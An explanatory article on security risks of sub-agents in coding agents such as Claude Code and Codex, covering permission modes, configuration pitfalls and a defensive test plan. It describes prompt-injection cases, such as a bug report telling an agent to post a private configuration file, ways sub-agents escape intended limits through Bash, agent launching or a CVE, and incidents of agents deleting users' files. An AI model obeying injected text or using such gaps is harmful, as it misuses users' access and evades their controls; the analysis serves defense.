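# Security risks of sub-agent spawning in agentic coding tools

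## How coding tools create sub-agents and why this matters for security

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and history), edits files, runs commands and tests, and in some setups submits the finished change. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two prominent examples. Both can start other agents, called sub-agents, and hand them parts of a job. The agent the user talks to is the main agent, and an agent that starts a sub-agent is that sub-agent's parent. The main agent and all the sub-agents below it form a delegation tree.

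The damage a mistake can do depends on what the agent may do without asking. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding tools into six levels, from L0, where the tool completes the line a developer is typing, to L5, where it starts maintenance work on its own. The paper singles out L3 and L4. At L3 the tool begins to run commands, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At L4 a person reviews only the outcome, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone looks. The levels describe how people use a tool, and one product can sit at several of them. Delegation to sub-agents plausibly pushes use to higher levels, because someone willing to approve every command from one agent will struggle to do so for thirty.

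### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which Jha and colleagues call the host, turns the text into action. The host first assembles the context window, the block of text the model reads at one time, from the user's request, project instruction files such as AGENTS.md, and some source code. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request for an action such as reading a file or running the tests. The host carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

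Researchers know the pattern as ReAct, a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use a plain version of this loop as their main control structure. (Claude Code was not among the 13, because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source.)

Only the host, not the model, accesses the disk and the network, so any limit that must hold regardless of the model's output has to be enforced by the host or the operating system. The model receives the user's request, source files and error logs from third-party packages in the same stream of text, and has to determine which parts are instructions.

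Starting a sub-agent is one more tool call in this loop. In Claude Code the tool is simply named Agent.

### One delegation from start to finish

When a developer asks Claude Code why the login tests have been failing since last week, the main agent can search the history itself or delegate the work to a sub-agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the model decides by comparing the request with a short description of each available type of sub-agent. By contrast, an earlier guide, OpenAI's *Subagents*, stated that Codex would start sub-agents only on explicit request. By September 2026, OpenAI had widened this rule for Codex on a user's own machine, so that an AGENTS.md file or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) can also call for delegation. Instruction files usually live in the repository, so anyone who can change the repository may now be able to influence whether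 sub-agents start.

To delegate a task, the main agent writes a message to the sub-agent. For example, it might ask which commit broke the tests, forbid any edits, and request the commit and a one-paragraph explanation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every task message state the exact question, the files and tools the sub-agent may use, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The user normally writes none of this. Even when the user names a particular sub-agent, the main agent writes the message. Codex also encrypts some of these messages, which makes them even harder to check.

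The sub-agent then runs its own loop in its own context window. In Claude Code, an ordinary sub-agent starts with its own system prompt (the standing instructions for its role), the task message, usually the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the repository's state. It does not receive the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has already read. A developer's earlier instruction to leave the payments folder alone therefore reaches the sub-agent only if the main agent repeats it or an instruction file contains it.

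The sub-agent may make dozens of tool calls to read old commits and run the tests against each. The host stores these calls, their results and the sub-agent's messages in a transcript. When the sub-agent finishes, only its final text, the report, goes back to the main agent. The main agent reads that a certain commit shortened the lifetime of login tokens, and continues without having seen any of the test logs.

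### Why tools delegate

Coding tools create sub-agents mainly to keep logs and other intermediate output out of the main agent's context. According to OpenAI, long sessions deteriorate because intermediate output buries useful information ("context pollution") and because the model's performance declines as less relevant detail accumulates ("context rot"). A sub-agent keeps this output in its own context and returns a summary. But the omitted output is also the evidence a security reviewer needs, and the main agent can't confirm that commands it never saw were safe.

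Coding tools also use sub-agents to examine separate parts of a codebase at once, though OpenAI advises starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, since agents that edit code simultaneously can create conflicts. Sub-agents can also specialize, so a reviewer and a debugger can have different instructions, tools and models. A sub-agent can run on a cheaper model, but each one does its own model and tool work, and OpenAI warns that a run with sub-agents uses more tokens (the units of text in which providers measure use) than a comparable run with one agent.

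Delegation can improve security too. Anthropic lists enforcing constraints as one benefit of delegation, and Claude Code's built-in Explore sub-agent, which searches code, has no tools for writing or editing files. But someone has to set such limits. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and found that, in all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could.

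### Forks, background work, nesting and scripts

The login example used an ordinary sub-agent, which starts without its parent's conversation. A fork starts with a copy of that whole conversation and the same system prompt and tools. It suits work that would take too much explaining to an ordinary sub-agent, and it costs less than giving an ordinary sub-agent the same background because it can reuse text the model has already processed. It also carries over anything sensitive or hostile in the conversation. Anthropic has turned fork mode on by default in recent versions of Claude Code, so the main agent can start a fork without a request from the user.

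A background sub-agent runs while the main conversation continues. Claude Code normally starts the main agent's sub-agents this way. The user can keep working, but two or more agents may then be changing the same files at once. A nested sub-agent is started by another sub-agent. For example, a reviewer sub-agent might start a separate verifier for each bug it finds. A sub-agent can be both nested and in the background.

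Scripted workflows differ from the other kinds, in which the main agent decides turn by turn what to start next. In what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a JavaScript program that starts the sub-agents, and a separate runtime executes it. The program holds the loops, branching and intermediate results, so only the final answer enters the main agent's context. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes tens to hundreds of parallel sub-agents in one session, so a single answer can have a lot of activity behind it. But unlike decisions made turn by turn, the orchestration (the decisions about when sub-agents start, what they receive and how their results are used) exists as a file that a reviewer can read, and in some permission modes the user can inspect it before it runs.

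### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

An agent's actions are limited by its permission mode and its sandbox. The permission mode is a session setting that determines which actions run without asking the user. Claude Code's modes range from a manual one that prompts for approval to one that skips the prompts. A sandbox restricts access to files, the network and processes, and the operating system or a container enforces these limits regardless of the model's output. If a user tires of the prompts and approves everything, the permission mode offers less protection, but the sandbox still applies.

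Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. The sub-agent that searches for a faulty commit only needs to read the history and run tests, but it may well also have the keys to the production servers. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that programs an agent starts can receive cloud credentials because the host never removed them from the environment.

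These rules are urgent because of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in material it reads as instructions. Prompt injection is a modern case of the confused deputy, a problem Norm Hardy described in 1988, in which a program with authority misuses it on behalf of a party without any. The deputy, in his words, "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and it cannot keep the two apart. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* identifies a coding agent's two masters as the person who installed it and whichever outside document or tool description it last retrieved.

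A developer might ask an agent to sort the bug reports on a public project, where anyone on the internet can file a report. One report contains an instruction to post the contents of a private configuration file in a public reply. The file is on the developer's laptop, and only the developer has the right to read it. If the agent treats the instruction as part of its job, it uses the developer's access to open the file and post its contents. This can happen without any permission check failing, because the developer's agent is allowed to read files and post replies.

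The sub-agent that reads the bug report might not act on the stranger's request itself, but instead pass it to the parent as a finding that the project needs the configuration file attached. The parent then receives the request from its own sub-agent rather than directly from the stranger. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the failure to the receiving agent treating the request as authorized.

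The same work describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches another agent to take the forbidden action. Giving every sub-agent exactly its parent's authority would prevent this, though it fits poorly with the principle of least privilege. Real products don't always work this way. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's definition can connect it to MCP servers (outside programs that supply extra tools through the Model Context Protocol) that the main agent cannot use. Teams have a sensible reason to do this, which is to keep a risky tool away from the main conversation, but it means a reviewer can't infer what a sub-agent can access from what its parent can access.

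### How a tree grows

Nesting multiplies the number of agents quickly. If each agent starts three sub-agents and the tree has three layers below the main agent, the first layer holds 3 sub-agents, the second 9 and the third 27:

3 + 9 + 27 = 39

If each agent creates *b* sub-agents, *d* layers contain *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ sub-agents in total. By default, Claude Code allows three layers and at most 20 sub-agents running at once, so a tree with more than 20 would have to fill in stages.

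Those 39 sub-agents leave 39 transcripts, besides the main agent's own, and produce 39 reports, of which the main agent normally receives three. The 27 sub-agents at the bottom report to the nine above them, the nine summarize those reports for the three above them, and the three report to the main agent. A detail from the bottom layer therefore passes through three rounds of summary. If each report independently had an 80% chance of keeping a given detail (a figure chosen only for illustration), the detail would reach the main agent about half the time, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. The lost detail could easily be a deleted file or an odd instruction in a web page.

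Anyone who reviews a run like this has to establish what each agent could do, what it was told, and what it did. What an agent could do depends on the tools, permissions and sandbox in force when it ran. To see what it was told, the reviewer needs the task message and whatever else entered its context. To see what it did, the reviewer needs the transcript and preferably independent traces such as the repository's history, because a report is only the sub-agent's own account of its work. In the login example, the task message forbade edits, but the reviewer would still have to check whether the sub-agent could edit files and whether it did.

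### Incidents in which delegation was a cause

Coding agents have caused plenty of harm, mostly without any visible contribution from sub-agents. If a single agent taking the same steps in turn would have produced the same failure, delegation was at most incidental.

*A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes the clearest documented case that passes the test. On 15 September 2026, a sub-agent added 25 draft posts to a file in a project folder while its parent was resolving a conflict in the same folder using git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The parent finished with a command that skips the conflicting change, and git discarded the 25 drafts as well. Git could not restore them because nobody had committed them. The team recovered them from a copy the sub-agent happened to have left outside the repository. Each agent's actions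 were ordinary on their own, and the sub-agent had already reported success.

Rulestack also gives a reproduction without AI, in which a second party edits a file while a conflict is open. So the underlying fault, two writers working in one folder, is an old one, and delegation added the second writer. Claude Code can give a sub-agent its own copy of the repository, which would probably have kept the drafts from interfering with the parent's work, but someone has to choose that option.

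Two weaker cases are similar. *i told a sub agent to check before committing* (2026) describes how one commit in a repository shared by several agents included unrelated changes that were waiting there, though nothing was lost. Minutes earlier, the person who made the commit had written a warning about this mistake into a sub-agent's instructions. On the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, a user's complaint titled *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* describes parallel sub-agents overwriting uncommitted work, after which the agent kept regenerating the lost material instead of stopping to ask. This is one user's account, and the user proposes giving parallel sub-agents separate sets of files to write to.

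These are accidents, with lost work or muddled history as the result. No attacker appears in any of them.

A single agent could have caused most of the better-known incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that a model in Codex had deleted users' files, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Most commonly, he said, the user had enabled full access without a sandbox, and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. Nor were sub-agents needed for the loss covered in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, which allegedly involved Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces that loss to a type of link between folders. Delegation could still make such errors more likely, since OpenAI says Codex applies the parent's live sandbox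 and approval choices, including full access, to each sub-agent it starts.

Larger collections confirm that ordinary failures dominate. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) gathered 547 confirmed safety failures from public issue trackers and concluded that the most consequential ones arose during normal tasks, without any adversary. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents involving AI agents of all kinds, 67 of them with coding agents. Untrusted instructions, the root cause of prompt injection, account for 82 of the 199. Only 72 caused harm in the wild, while 89 were attacks researchers demonstrated on a shipped product.

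As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an outsider harming a coding tool's user by exploiting delegation itself. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the labelers behind the 199-incident catalog read a summary of each incident and picked the one root cause that fit best. If a hostile instruction had passed through two sub-agents before leading to a command, they would most likely have filed the incident under untrusted instructions, and the count would not have shown that sub-agents were involved.

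## Working out what a sub-agent is allowed to do

A developer defines a custom sub-agent in Claude Code by writing a short file. The header holds settings such as the sub-agent's name, tools and permission mode, and the text below it becomes the system prompt. The sub-agent's permissions also depend on the session in which it starts, which can override the file's settings, so reading the header alone often gives the wrong answer.

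A reviewer has to work out which tools the sub-agent has and which calls to those tools will run without anyone's approval. A sub-agent without the Write tool cannot call it in any permission mode. But if it has Bash, which runs shell commands, it can still create a file whenever the mode allows the command.

### The procedure in Claude Code

Anthropic spreads the rules over several pages of documentation. Put in order, they give this procedure:

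1. Find the agent file that applies, since several can share a name.
2. List the built-in and MCP tools of the parent.
3. Take away the tools that Claude Code withholds from all sub-agents and, for a background sub-agent, the further tools it withholds there.
4. Take away the tools on the file's deny list, `disallowedTools`.
5. If the file has an allow list, `tools`, keep only the remaining tools that appear on it. If it has no such list, keep them all.
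6. Check whether the file's `mcpServers` or `memory` field adds tools.
7. Resolve the permission mode from the session's mode and the file's `permissionMode`.
8. Apply the session's hooks, permission rules and sandbox to each call.

When sub-agents share a name, Claude Code gives priority to the one from the organization's managed settings, followed by the command line, the project, the user's home folder, and plugins. A file in a repository therefore replaces a developer's personal sub-agent of the same name, and it can also replace a built-in one. For example, a project's agent file named Explore replaces the built-in search sub-agent, which normally has no tools for writing, with whatever the file defines.

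Step 3 does little to restrict a sub-agent, and a fork skips it entirely. Claude Code withholds some tools from all sub-agents, mostly ones for managing the session, such as asking the user a question or starting a scripted workflow. It also withholds the Agent tool once the delegation tree reaches its depth limit. A background sub-agent keeps every MCP tool and about twenty built-in ones, including Read, Write, Edit, Bash and WebFetch. So a file whose header contains only a name and a description produces a sub-agent that can edit files, run commands and call every connected MCP server.

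Nested sub-agents make step 2 less certain. Anthropic says sub-agents inherit the tools of the main conversation, which is the parent only for the first layer. If this is literally true, a reviewer that has only Read and Agent could start a general-purpose sub-agent that has Write and Bash. Anthropic advises leaving Agent out of a reviewer's tools to keep it read-only, which suggests the literal reading is right.

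### Which permission mode wins

The table shows which mode a sub-agent runs in for each combination of the session's mode and the mode set in the agent file, according to Anthropic's documentation for current versions. If the file sets no mode, the sub-agent uses the session's mode.

| Session mode | Effect of the mode | File sets plan | File sets acceptEdits | File sets bypassPermissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
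| default | asks before edits and most commands | plan | acceptEdits | default |
| dontAsk | denies whatever would have prompted | plan | acceptEdits | dontAsk |
| plan | explores without editing | plan | plan | plan |
| acceptEdits | approves file changes inside the project | acceptEdits | acceptEdits | acceptEdits |
| auto | a classifier model reviews actions | auto | auto | auto |
| bypassPermissions | approves nearly everything | bypassPermissions | bypassPermissions | bypassPermissions |

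For the plan row, Anthropic gives a reason in its guide to the Agent SDK, the library for building programs on Claude Code: handing work to a sub-agent should not be a way around reviewing the plan. The other rows fit least privilege less well. In the three permissive modes at the bottom, a file cannot make a sub-agent stricter than the session. In default and dontAsk, a file can make it looser. A team might run unattended jobs in dontAsk precisely so that anything unapproved fails, and a project file could still put one sub-agent in acceptEdits, where edits inside the project go through. (Sub-agents in scripted workflows follow rules of their own, which Anthropic's documentation misdescribed as of version 2.1.168, according to PromptArmor's *Claude dynamic workflows use incorrect permissions*.)

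According to Anthropic's changelog, since autumn 2026 interactive terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode rather than default mode when the user has configured nothing else. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the `permissionMode` in every agent file. Programs built on the Agent SDK still start in default mode, so the same agent file can behave differently on a developer's laptop and in an automated job.

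The last column of the table also depends on the version. Anthropic notes that its exception for bypassPermissions requires version 2.1.267 or later. Before this version, then, a file with that setting could let a sub-agent run without permission prompts while the main conversation still required approval, and a cloned repository can contain such a file. Version 2.1.267 came out on 9 September 2026, so anyone reviewing a run from around then needs the exact version number. The change was easy to miss. *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) counts 53 changes in the release, two of them security fixes. It covers a stricter default for three administrator settings that Claude Code cannot read and a repaired path check for plugin marketplaces, but it does not mention bypassPermissions.

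### From the mode to a single call

Within a given permission mode, a tool call may run, prompt the user or fail. Claude Code checks each call in a fixed order: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally the user or a program that answers for the user. Hooks and deny rules come before the mode, so they can block a call even in bypassPermissions. Allow rules come after it, so a short list of allowed tools does not restrict a session in bypassPermissions. In an agent file, `tools` limits which tools the sub-agent has, but the similarly named `allowed_tools` in the Agent SDK only approves tools in advance and leaves the others available.

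A deny rule overrides an ask rule, and an ask rule overrides an allow rule, regardless of how specific each rule is or which settings file it comes from. According to Anthropic's reference on permissions, a deny rule that names only a tool hides the tool from the model, while one with a pattern, such as `Bash(git push *)`, blocks matching commands. Because the pattern matches the text of the command, the same program invoked in another form can get past it, and Anthropic warns that these rules are not a security boundary around a program. A rule against reading a file also doesn't stop a Python script from opening the file directly.

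Mods, which are add-ons that can take part in permission checks, are an exception to the priority of deny rules. In a session with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Since 9 November 2026, Claude Code has also turned on Claude-written mods without asking the user in sessions that use auto or bypassPermissions mode. It is worth checking whether such a mod could overrule the user's deny rules before relying on those rules in an unmanaged session.

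The sandbox further limits what the permission rules allow, but only for shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own file tools and MCP servers run outside it. According to course slides from UT Austin, the sandbox is off by default, which leaves only the permission rules. When it is on, sandboxed Bash commands normally run without a prompt, because Claude Code treats the sandbox, which is a firmer limit, as a substitute for asking the user.

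### A worked example

Suppose a team writes an agent file called auditor for reviewing code. The file sets `permissionMode: plan` and `tools: Read, Grep, Bash`, and has no other fields that affect access. A developer is working in acceptEdits mode with no extra rules or hooks and with the sandbox off. The main agent starts auditor in the background, as it normally does.

The parent has the usual built-in tools and perhaps some MCP servers. The background restrictions don't remove Read, Grep or Bash. The file has no deny list, and its allow list then removes every other tool, so the sub-agent has no Write, Edit or MCP tools. So far, this is what the team wanted.

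Because the session is in acceptEdits mode, Claude Code ignores the plan setting in auditor's file and runs auditor in acceptEdits too. Besides the editing tools, that mode approves a set of shell commands, including `touch`, `cp`, `mv`, `sed` and `rm`, on paths inside the project. Auditor can therefore create, change and delete source files without a prompt, although its file sets the mode to plan and gives it no writing tools. Commands that aren't simple file operations still need approval, as do operations on paths outside the project. Since version 2.1.160, writes to certain files that can run code, such as shell startup files and some build settings, also need approval (Anthropic, 2026).

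If the session is in default mode instead, the sub-agent gets the same tools, but the file's plan setting takes effect. Read-only commands still run freely. Unless an allow rule already covers it, a command that creates a file goes to auto mode's classifier if available, or through the ordinary permission checks if not. If the developer has configured no mode and the session starts in auto, Claude Code again ignores the plan setting, and the classifier applies the main conversation's rules.

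The obvious fix is to remove Bash from the list. With only Read and Grep, auditor cannot write a file in any of the six modes, because no mode can approve a call to a tool that isn't there. Anthropic's documentation says that a sample sub-agent called "safe-researcher", which has Read, Grep, Glob and Bash, can't edit or write files. It does lack the dedicated tools for editing and writing files, but Bash can do both.

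### Settings that mislead a reader

Claude Code ignores header fields it doesn't recognize and reports no error in the session. Field names are case-sensitive, so if someone writes `disallowedtools` instead of `disallowedTools`, the sub-agent keeps every tool the deny list was meant to remove. Since version 2.1.296, the debug log has listed up to five unrecognized fields per file, but users see them only if they start Claude Code with debugging on. A header that doesn't parse at all is arguably worse, because Claude Code skips the whole file. The main agent may then give the job to another sub-agent, quite possibly the general-purpose one, which has every available tool.

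The `disallowedTools` field does not support the command patterns that the session's deny rules accept. If a file lists `Bash(git push *)` there, Claude Code removes Bash entirely. This gives the sub-agent less access than intended, but somebody is likely to notice that the tests no longer run and delete the entry, which also removes its restriction on `git push`. The pattern belongs under `permissions.deny` in the session's settings, where it blocks the matching commands and leaves the rest of Bash available.

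Restrictions on further delegation can disappear too. When a whole session runs as a named agent, `Agent(worker, researcher)` in that agent's `tools` field lets it start only those two types. If the same entry is in a sub-agent's file, Claude Code ignores the list in parentheses and lets the sub-agent start any type, as long as the depth limit allows it. A rule such as `Agent(Explore)` in the session's deny list does block the named type.

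The same file can also give a sub-agent different tools in the foreground and the background. If `tools` names a built-in tool that background sub-agents may not have, Claude Code drops it without an error unless that would leave the list empty. A resumed sub-agent keeps the tools it had when it first ran. Sub-agents normally run in the background, so a reviewer who tests a file in the foreground may see different tools from the ones users get.

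The `memory` field is the one most likely to give a sub-agent more access than a careful author intended. It gives the sub-agent a folder for notes that lasts between sessions, and Claude Code automatically enables Read, Write and Edit so that the sub-agent can use it. A sub-agent with `tools: Read, Grep` and a memory folder therefore also has Write and Edit. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores `permissionMode`, `hooks` and `mcpServers` in an agent file that comes from a plugin. But if a developer copies the file into the project's own agents folder, `permissionMode` takes effect at once, and `hooks` and `mcpServers` take effect after the developer has trusted the folder.

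Session rules can also protect less than they appear to. The deny rule `Write(docs/**)` matches no call, because Claude Code checks all file writing against `Edit` rules. A path with one leading slash starts at a folder tied to the settings file, while a path from the root of the disk needs two. So in a user's personal settings, a deny rule for `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a secrets folder inside the Claude configuration folder and nothing in the project.

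### How Codex and OpenCode resolve the same question

Codex has separate settings for what a command can do and when the user must approve it, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the sandbox mode and the approval policy. Network access is off by default. A sub-agent inherits the session's sandbox policy. In OpenAI's earlier guide to sub-agents, an agent file can set its own `sandbox_mode` or MCP servers, and any of these fields it omits come from the parent. Codex applies the parent's live choices to every sub-agent, and these override the file.

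A Codex version of auditor would set its sandbox to read-only. In an ordinary session, any command that tries to create a file fails because the operating system blocks the write, regardless of the command's text. This is a much better guarantee than Claude Code's plan mode gives. But if the developer has switched the session to full access, the read-only line in the file has no effect. Both products therefore let a permissive choice by the user override a strict agent file. A Codex agent file can also loosen restrictions. One of OpenAI's own examples sets a sandbox that permits writing in the project, and the guide does not require an agent's settings to be stricter than its parent's.

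The names of these settings are changing. Codex now has permission profiles, which are named policies that combine file and network rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* tells administrators to remove `sandbox_mode` before they deploy a managed list of permitted profiles. An agent file from early 2026 may therefore define its limits with settings that an organization no longer uses.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, passes a parent agent's prohibition on editing files to its sub-agents. Otherwise, a parent in a read-only planning mode could have a sub-agent make the edits. OpenCode follows the last matching rule, and it places the inherited prohibition after the sub-agent's own rules, so the prohibition overrides even a definition that explicitly permits editing. In May, a contributor who found this too strict proposed a change on GitHub (2026) that would let a sub-agent edit files if its definition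 permits it. All other sub-agents would still inherit the prohibition.

The contributor regards a parent's restriction as a limit on the parent alone, not on any specialist it calls. On the stricter view, the restriction covers everything done on the parent's behalf. This is safer for planning modes, because the user chose read-only for the job and probably doesn't care which agent does the writing. However, it also prevents a coordinator that should never edit from delegating edits to a worker.

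### CVE-2026-44997 in OpenClaw

Limits on a sub-agent do little if it can start a child without them. OpenClaw, a general personal agent not specifically meant for coding, had this flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute dated 11 May, describes restricted sub-agents that could start child sessions through ACP, a route for running another agent as a separate session. The children did not inherit the limits on how deep the delegation tree could grow, how many children an agent could have, what the agent could control, or which other agents it could target.

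The cause was that OpenClaw could also create a child by starting an ACP session, and the code that did this did not carry over the limits for sub-agents. The developers' advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw's ACP child sessions inherit subagent security envelope constraints*, lists every version up to 2026.4.21 as affected. When version 2026.4.22 starts an ACP session, it works out and stores the child's limits, enforces the caps on depth and active children, and applies the inherited scope of control.

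The severity scores are modest, at 2.3 out of 10 under the current scoring system and 4.3 under the older one. The detailed rating in OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) assumes an attacker who already has some privileges, and lists a low impact on data integrity and none on confidentiality. This seems to conflict with the entry's warning that attackers might reach restricted resources, and the real impact presumably depends on what the unrestricted child can reach in a given installation. None of the three records describes an actual attack. Reviewers of other tools can look for similar flaws by listing every way an agent can start another one and checking the limits on each.

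### Reports that deny rules missed sub-agents

Claude Code users have reported a similar failure, in which sub-agents ran commands that the session's deny rules should have stopped. theorydelta's *Claude Code deny rules do not enforce across MCP tools* (2026) traces the reports to five issues on the product's GitHub tracker (5465, 10906, 16461, 18950 and 25000). In issue 25000, which it describes most fully, the user had put Bash on the deny list, but sub-agents ran at least 22 shell commands without approval. One command read a shell startup file and another listed open network ports. If the rule named Bash as a whole, as the account suggests, the sub-agents should not have had the tool, so a quirk of pattern matching cannot explain the failure.

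Issue 25000 was closed as a duplicate in February 2026, and issue 5465 was closed as "not planned". theorydelta concludes from the second closure that Anthropic regards the gap as part of the architecture. The label does not establish this, because it shows only that nobody intended to work on the issue as filed and gives no reason. theorydelta also marks its evidence as "source-reviewed", so it seems to have relied on the users' accounts without reproducing the fault.

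The opposite fault appeared in the same period. According to cc-safe-setup (2026), from version 2.1.111 on, approvals that a user gave during a session did not reach sub-agents, which asked again or failed. The page attributes this to each sub-agent starting with a fresh permission state, and recommends writing the permissions into a settings file. This explanation doesn't fit the deny-rule reports well, since theorydelta places those rules in a settings file already. But both accounts suggest that in early 2026 parent agents did not reliably pass permissions to sub-agents.

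Anthropic's current documentation clearly states that deny rules in the session's settings apply to both the main conversation and sub-agents, and that hooks in those settings that run before tool calls also run before every sub-agent tool call. theorydelta last checked its findings on 27 April 2026, many releases ago, so both accounts could be correct if Anthropic has since fixed the fault. But the documentation only describes the intended behavior. By theorydelta's count, deny rules stopped working in some form three times between August 2025 and February 2026, which is a good reason to test the installed version after each upgrade.

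### A harmless test with 24 cases

The worked example can serve as the test. In it, auditor's file sets plan mode and gives it Read, Grep and Bash. The tester asks auditor to create an empty marker file inside a throwaway project, then checks whether the marker exists on disk. Repeating this in each of the six session modes, with auditor in the foreground and in the background, and at two depths of the delegation tree, makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 cases.

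The tester runs the test in a disposable container with no credentials, because four of the cases use bypassPermissions. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in that mode as the root user unless it detects a sandbox, so the container needs an ordinary user account. For the first round, the tester leaves Claude Code's own sandbox off and removes all allow rules, hooks and mods, because a sandbox or an allow rule could let the command through and hide the effect of the permission mode.

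For the foreground cases, the tester sets the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS` to 1, which makes the parent wait. For the background cases, the tester removes that variable and sets `background: true` in auditor's file. To reach the second depth, the main agent starts an intermediate sub-agent that has the Agent tool and whose only job is to start auditor. Claude Code's default depth limit allows this. According to OpenAI's earlier guide, Codex allows only one layer unless the user raises the limit, so a Codex version of the test has half as many cases per mode.

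The request should specify a plain `touch` command with a new file name for each case. acceptEdits approves `touch` only without options or wildcards. Setting `useAutoModeDuringPlan` to false also helps, because the command then goes through the ordinary permission checks in plan mode instead of the classifier. The tester refuses every prompt. For unattended runs, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, a setting Anthropic added on 6 November 2026, automatically denies any command that would have prompted the tester.

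The documented rules predict most of the results. In default, dontAsk and plan, auditor should run in plan mode, so the marker should be missing in all 12 cases. In acceptEdits and bypassPermissions, it should appear without a prompt in all eight. In the four auto mode cases, the classifier will probably allow such a harmless action, though the word "read-only" in auditor's instructions might affect the result. Neither depth nor running in the background should change anything, since Bash remains available and Anthropic defines the mode by reference to the main conversation. The predictions for the second depth are the least certain, because the documentation has little on how a nested sub-agent's permissions relate to those of the sub-agent that started it.

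A missing file doesn't prove that a permission check worked, because the model may have declined to write it after reading in its instructions that it is an auditor. The tester has to find the tool call in the auditor sub-agent's transcript and check whether Claude Code refused it. If there was no call, the run did not test permissions and has to be repeated. The sub-agent's own report that it "could not write the file" doesn't count as a result, since it may never have tried. Each entry should include the version number, the session mode, the exact command, whether a prompt appeared, and whether the file exists.

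If a marker appears in one of the 12 cases where it shouldn't, most likely Claude Code skipped the agent file or ignored a misspelled field, or an allow rule remained in a settings file the tester forgot. A difference between the two depths would be more interesting, because it would show that nested sub-agents follow an undocumented rule.

Two variations make the test more useful. First, the tester can remove Bash from auditor's tools, and no marker should then appear in any of the 24 cases. Second, the tester can keep Bash and add `Bash(touch *)` to the deny rules in the session's settings. Again, no marker should appear, even in bypassPermissions. If a marker does appear in this second variation, and the transcript confirms that auditor ran the plain `touch` command, the installed version has the fault that users described in the GitHub issues.

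## Checking who approves a sub-agent's actions

Tool calls that the rules and the permission mode don't decide need approval. With a single agent, the user has usually watched the work that led to the request. A sub-agent's request comes from a conversation the user may never have opened, and sometimes a second model approves or denies it instead of the user.

### One request from a background sub-agent

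Suppose a developer working in acceptEdits mode asks Claude Code to fix a rounding error. The main agent makes the fix and starts a background sub-agent, test-runner, to check it. Test-runner calls Bash to run `npm test`. The mode doesn't approve this command and no rule covers it, so the host doesn't run it yet. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows the permission prompt in the main session and names the sub-agent that made the call. If the developer approves, the host runs the tests and adds the output to test-runner's context. If the developer presses Esc, Claude Code denies that one call and test-runner continues without it.

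The developer may not have seen the task message, the files test-runner has read, or its earlier failed attempts. This hardly matters for `npm test`. But when a sub-agent asks to install a package, it may have found that package in the project's dependency list or in a stranger's bug report, and the command can be identical in both cases.

The missing context is in the sub-agent's transcript, which a developer using the terminal can open from the tree of running sub-agents in a panel below the input box. Few people will probably do this for a command that looks routine, especially when approval prompts arrive from several sub-agents in turn. Denying a call whose purpose is unclear causes little disruption, though, because the sub-agent keeps running and can report what it couldn't do.

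### What a lasting answer covers

Some answers to a permission prompt last beyond a single call, for example for the rest of the session. Claude Code applies such an answer to every agent in the session, including the main agent, even though the prompt names the agent that made the request.

Suppose the developer gets tired of approving test-runner's requests and allows `npm test` for the rest of the session. An hour later, the main agent starts another sub-agent, dependency-updater, to move the project to newer libraries. Following one library's upgrade notes, dependency-updater adds a setup step to `package.json`, the file that defines what `npm test` runs. The acceptEdits mode approves the edit. Dependency-updater then runs `npm test`, which the earlier grant covers, and the new setup step runs with the developer's account access unless a sandbox limits it. The developer sees no prompt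 for either action. They meant to let only test-runner run the tests as they stood at the time, but the grant lets any agent run `npm test`, even after the script has changed.

Switching to auto mode later might not help, because a narrow allow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` still applies there and takes precedence over the automatic review. A hook in test-runner's agent file is a better way to approve the command for that sub-agent alone, since Claude Code runs the hook only while the sub-agent is active.

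OpenAI (2026) says Codex users can similarly approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. It does not specify whether an approval given to one sub-agent extends to the others, so this is worth testing before relying on it.

### Requests in Codex and unattended runs

Codex keeps each agent in its own thread, and an inactive thread can request approval while the user is looking at the main one. OpenAI's guide to sub-agents says the request is labeled with the thread it came from, and the user can press "o" to open that thread before answering. The label may not show what the agent does, because an agent file can supply display nicknames. In OpenAI's example, three copies of a reviewer could appear as Atlas, Delta and Echo, which helps the user tell them apart, but the user still has to remember that they are reviewers.

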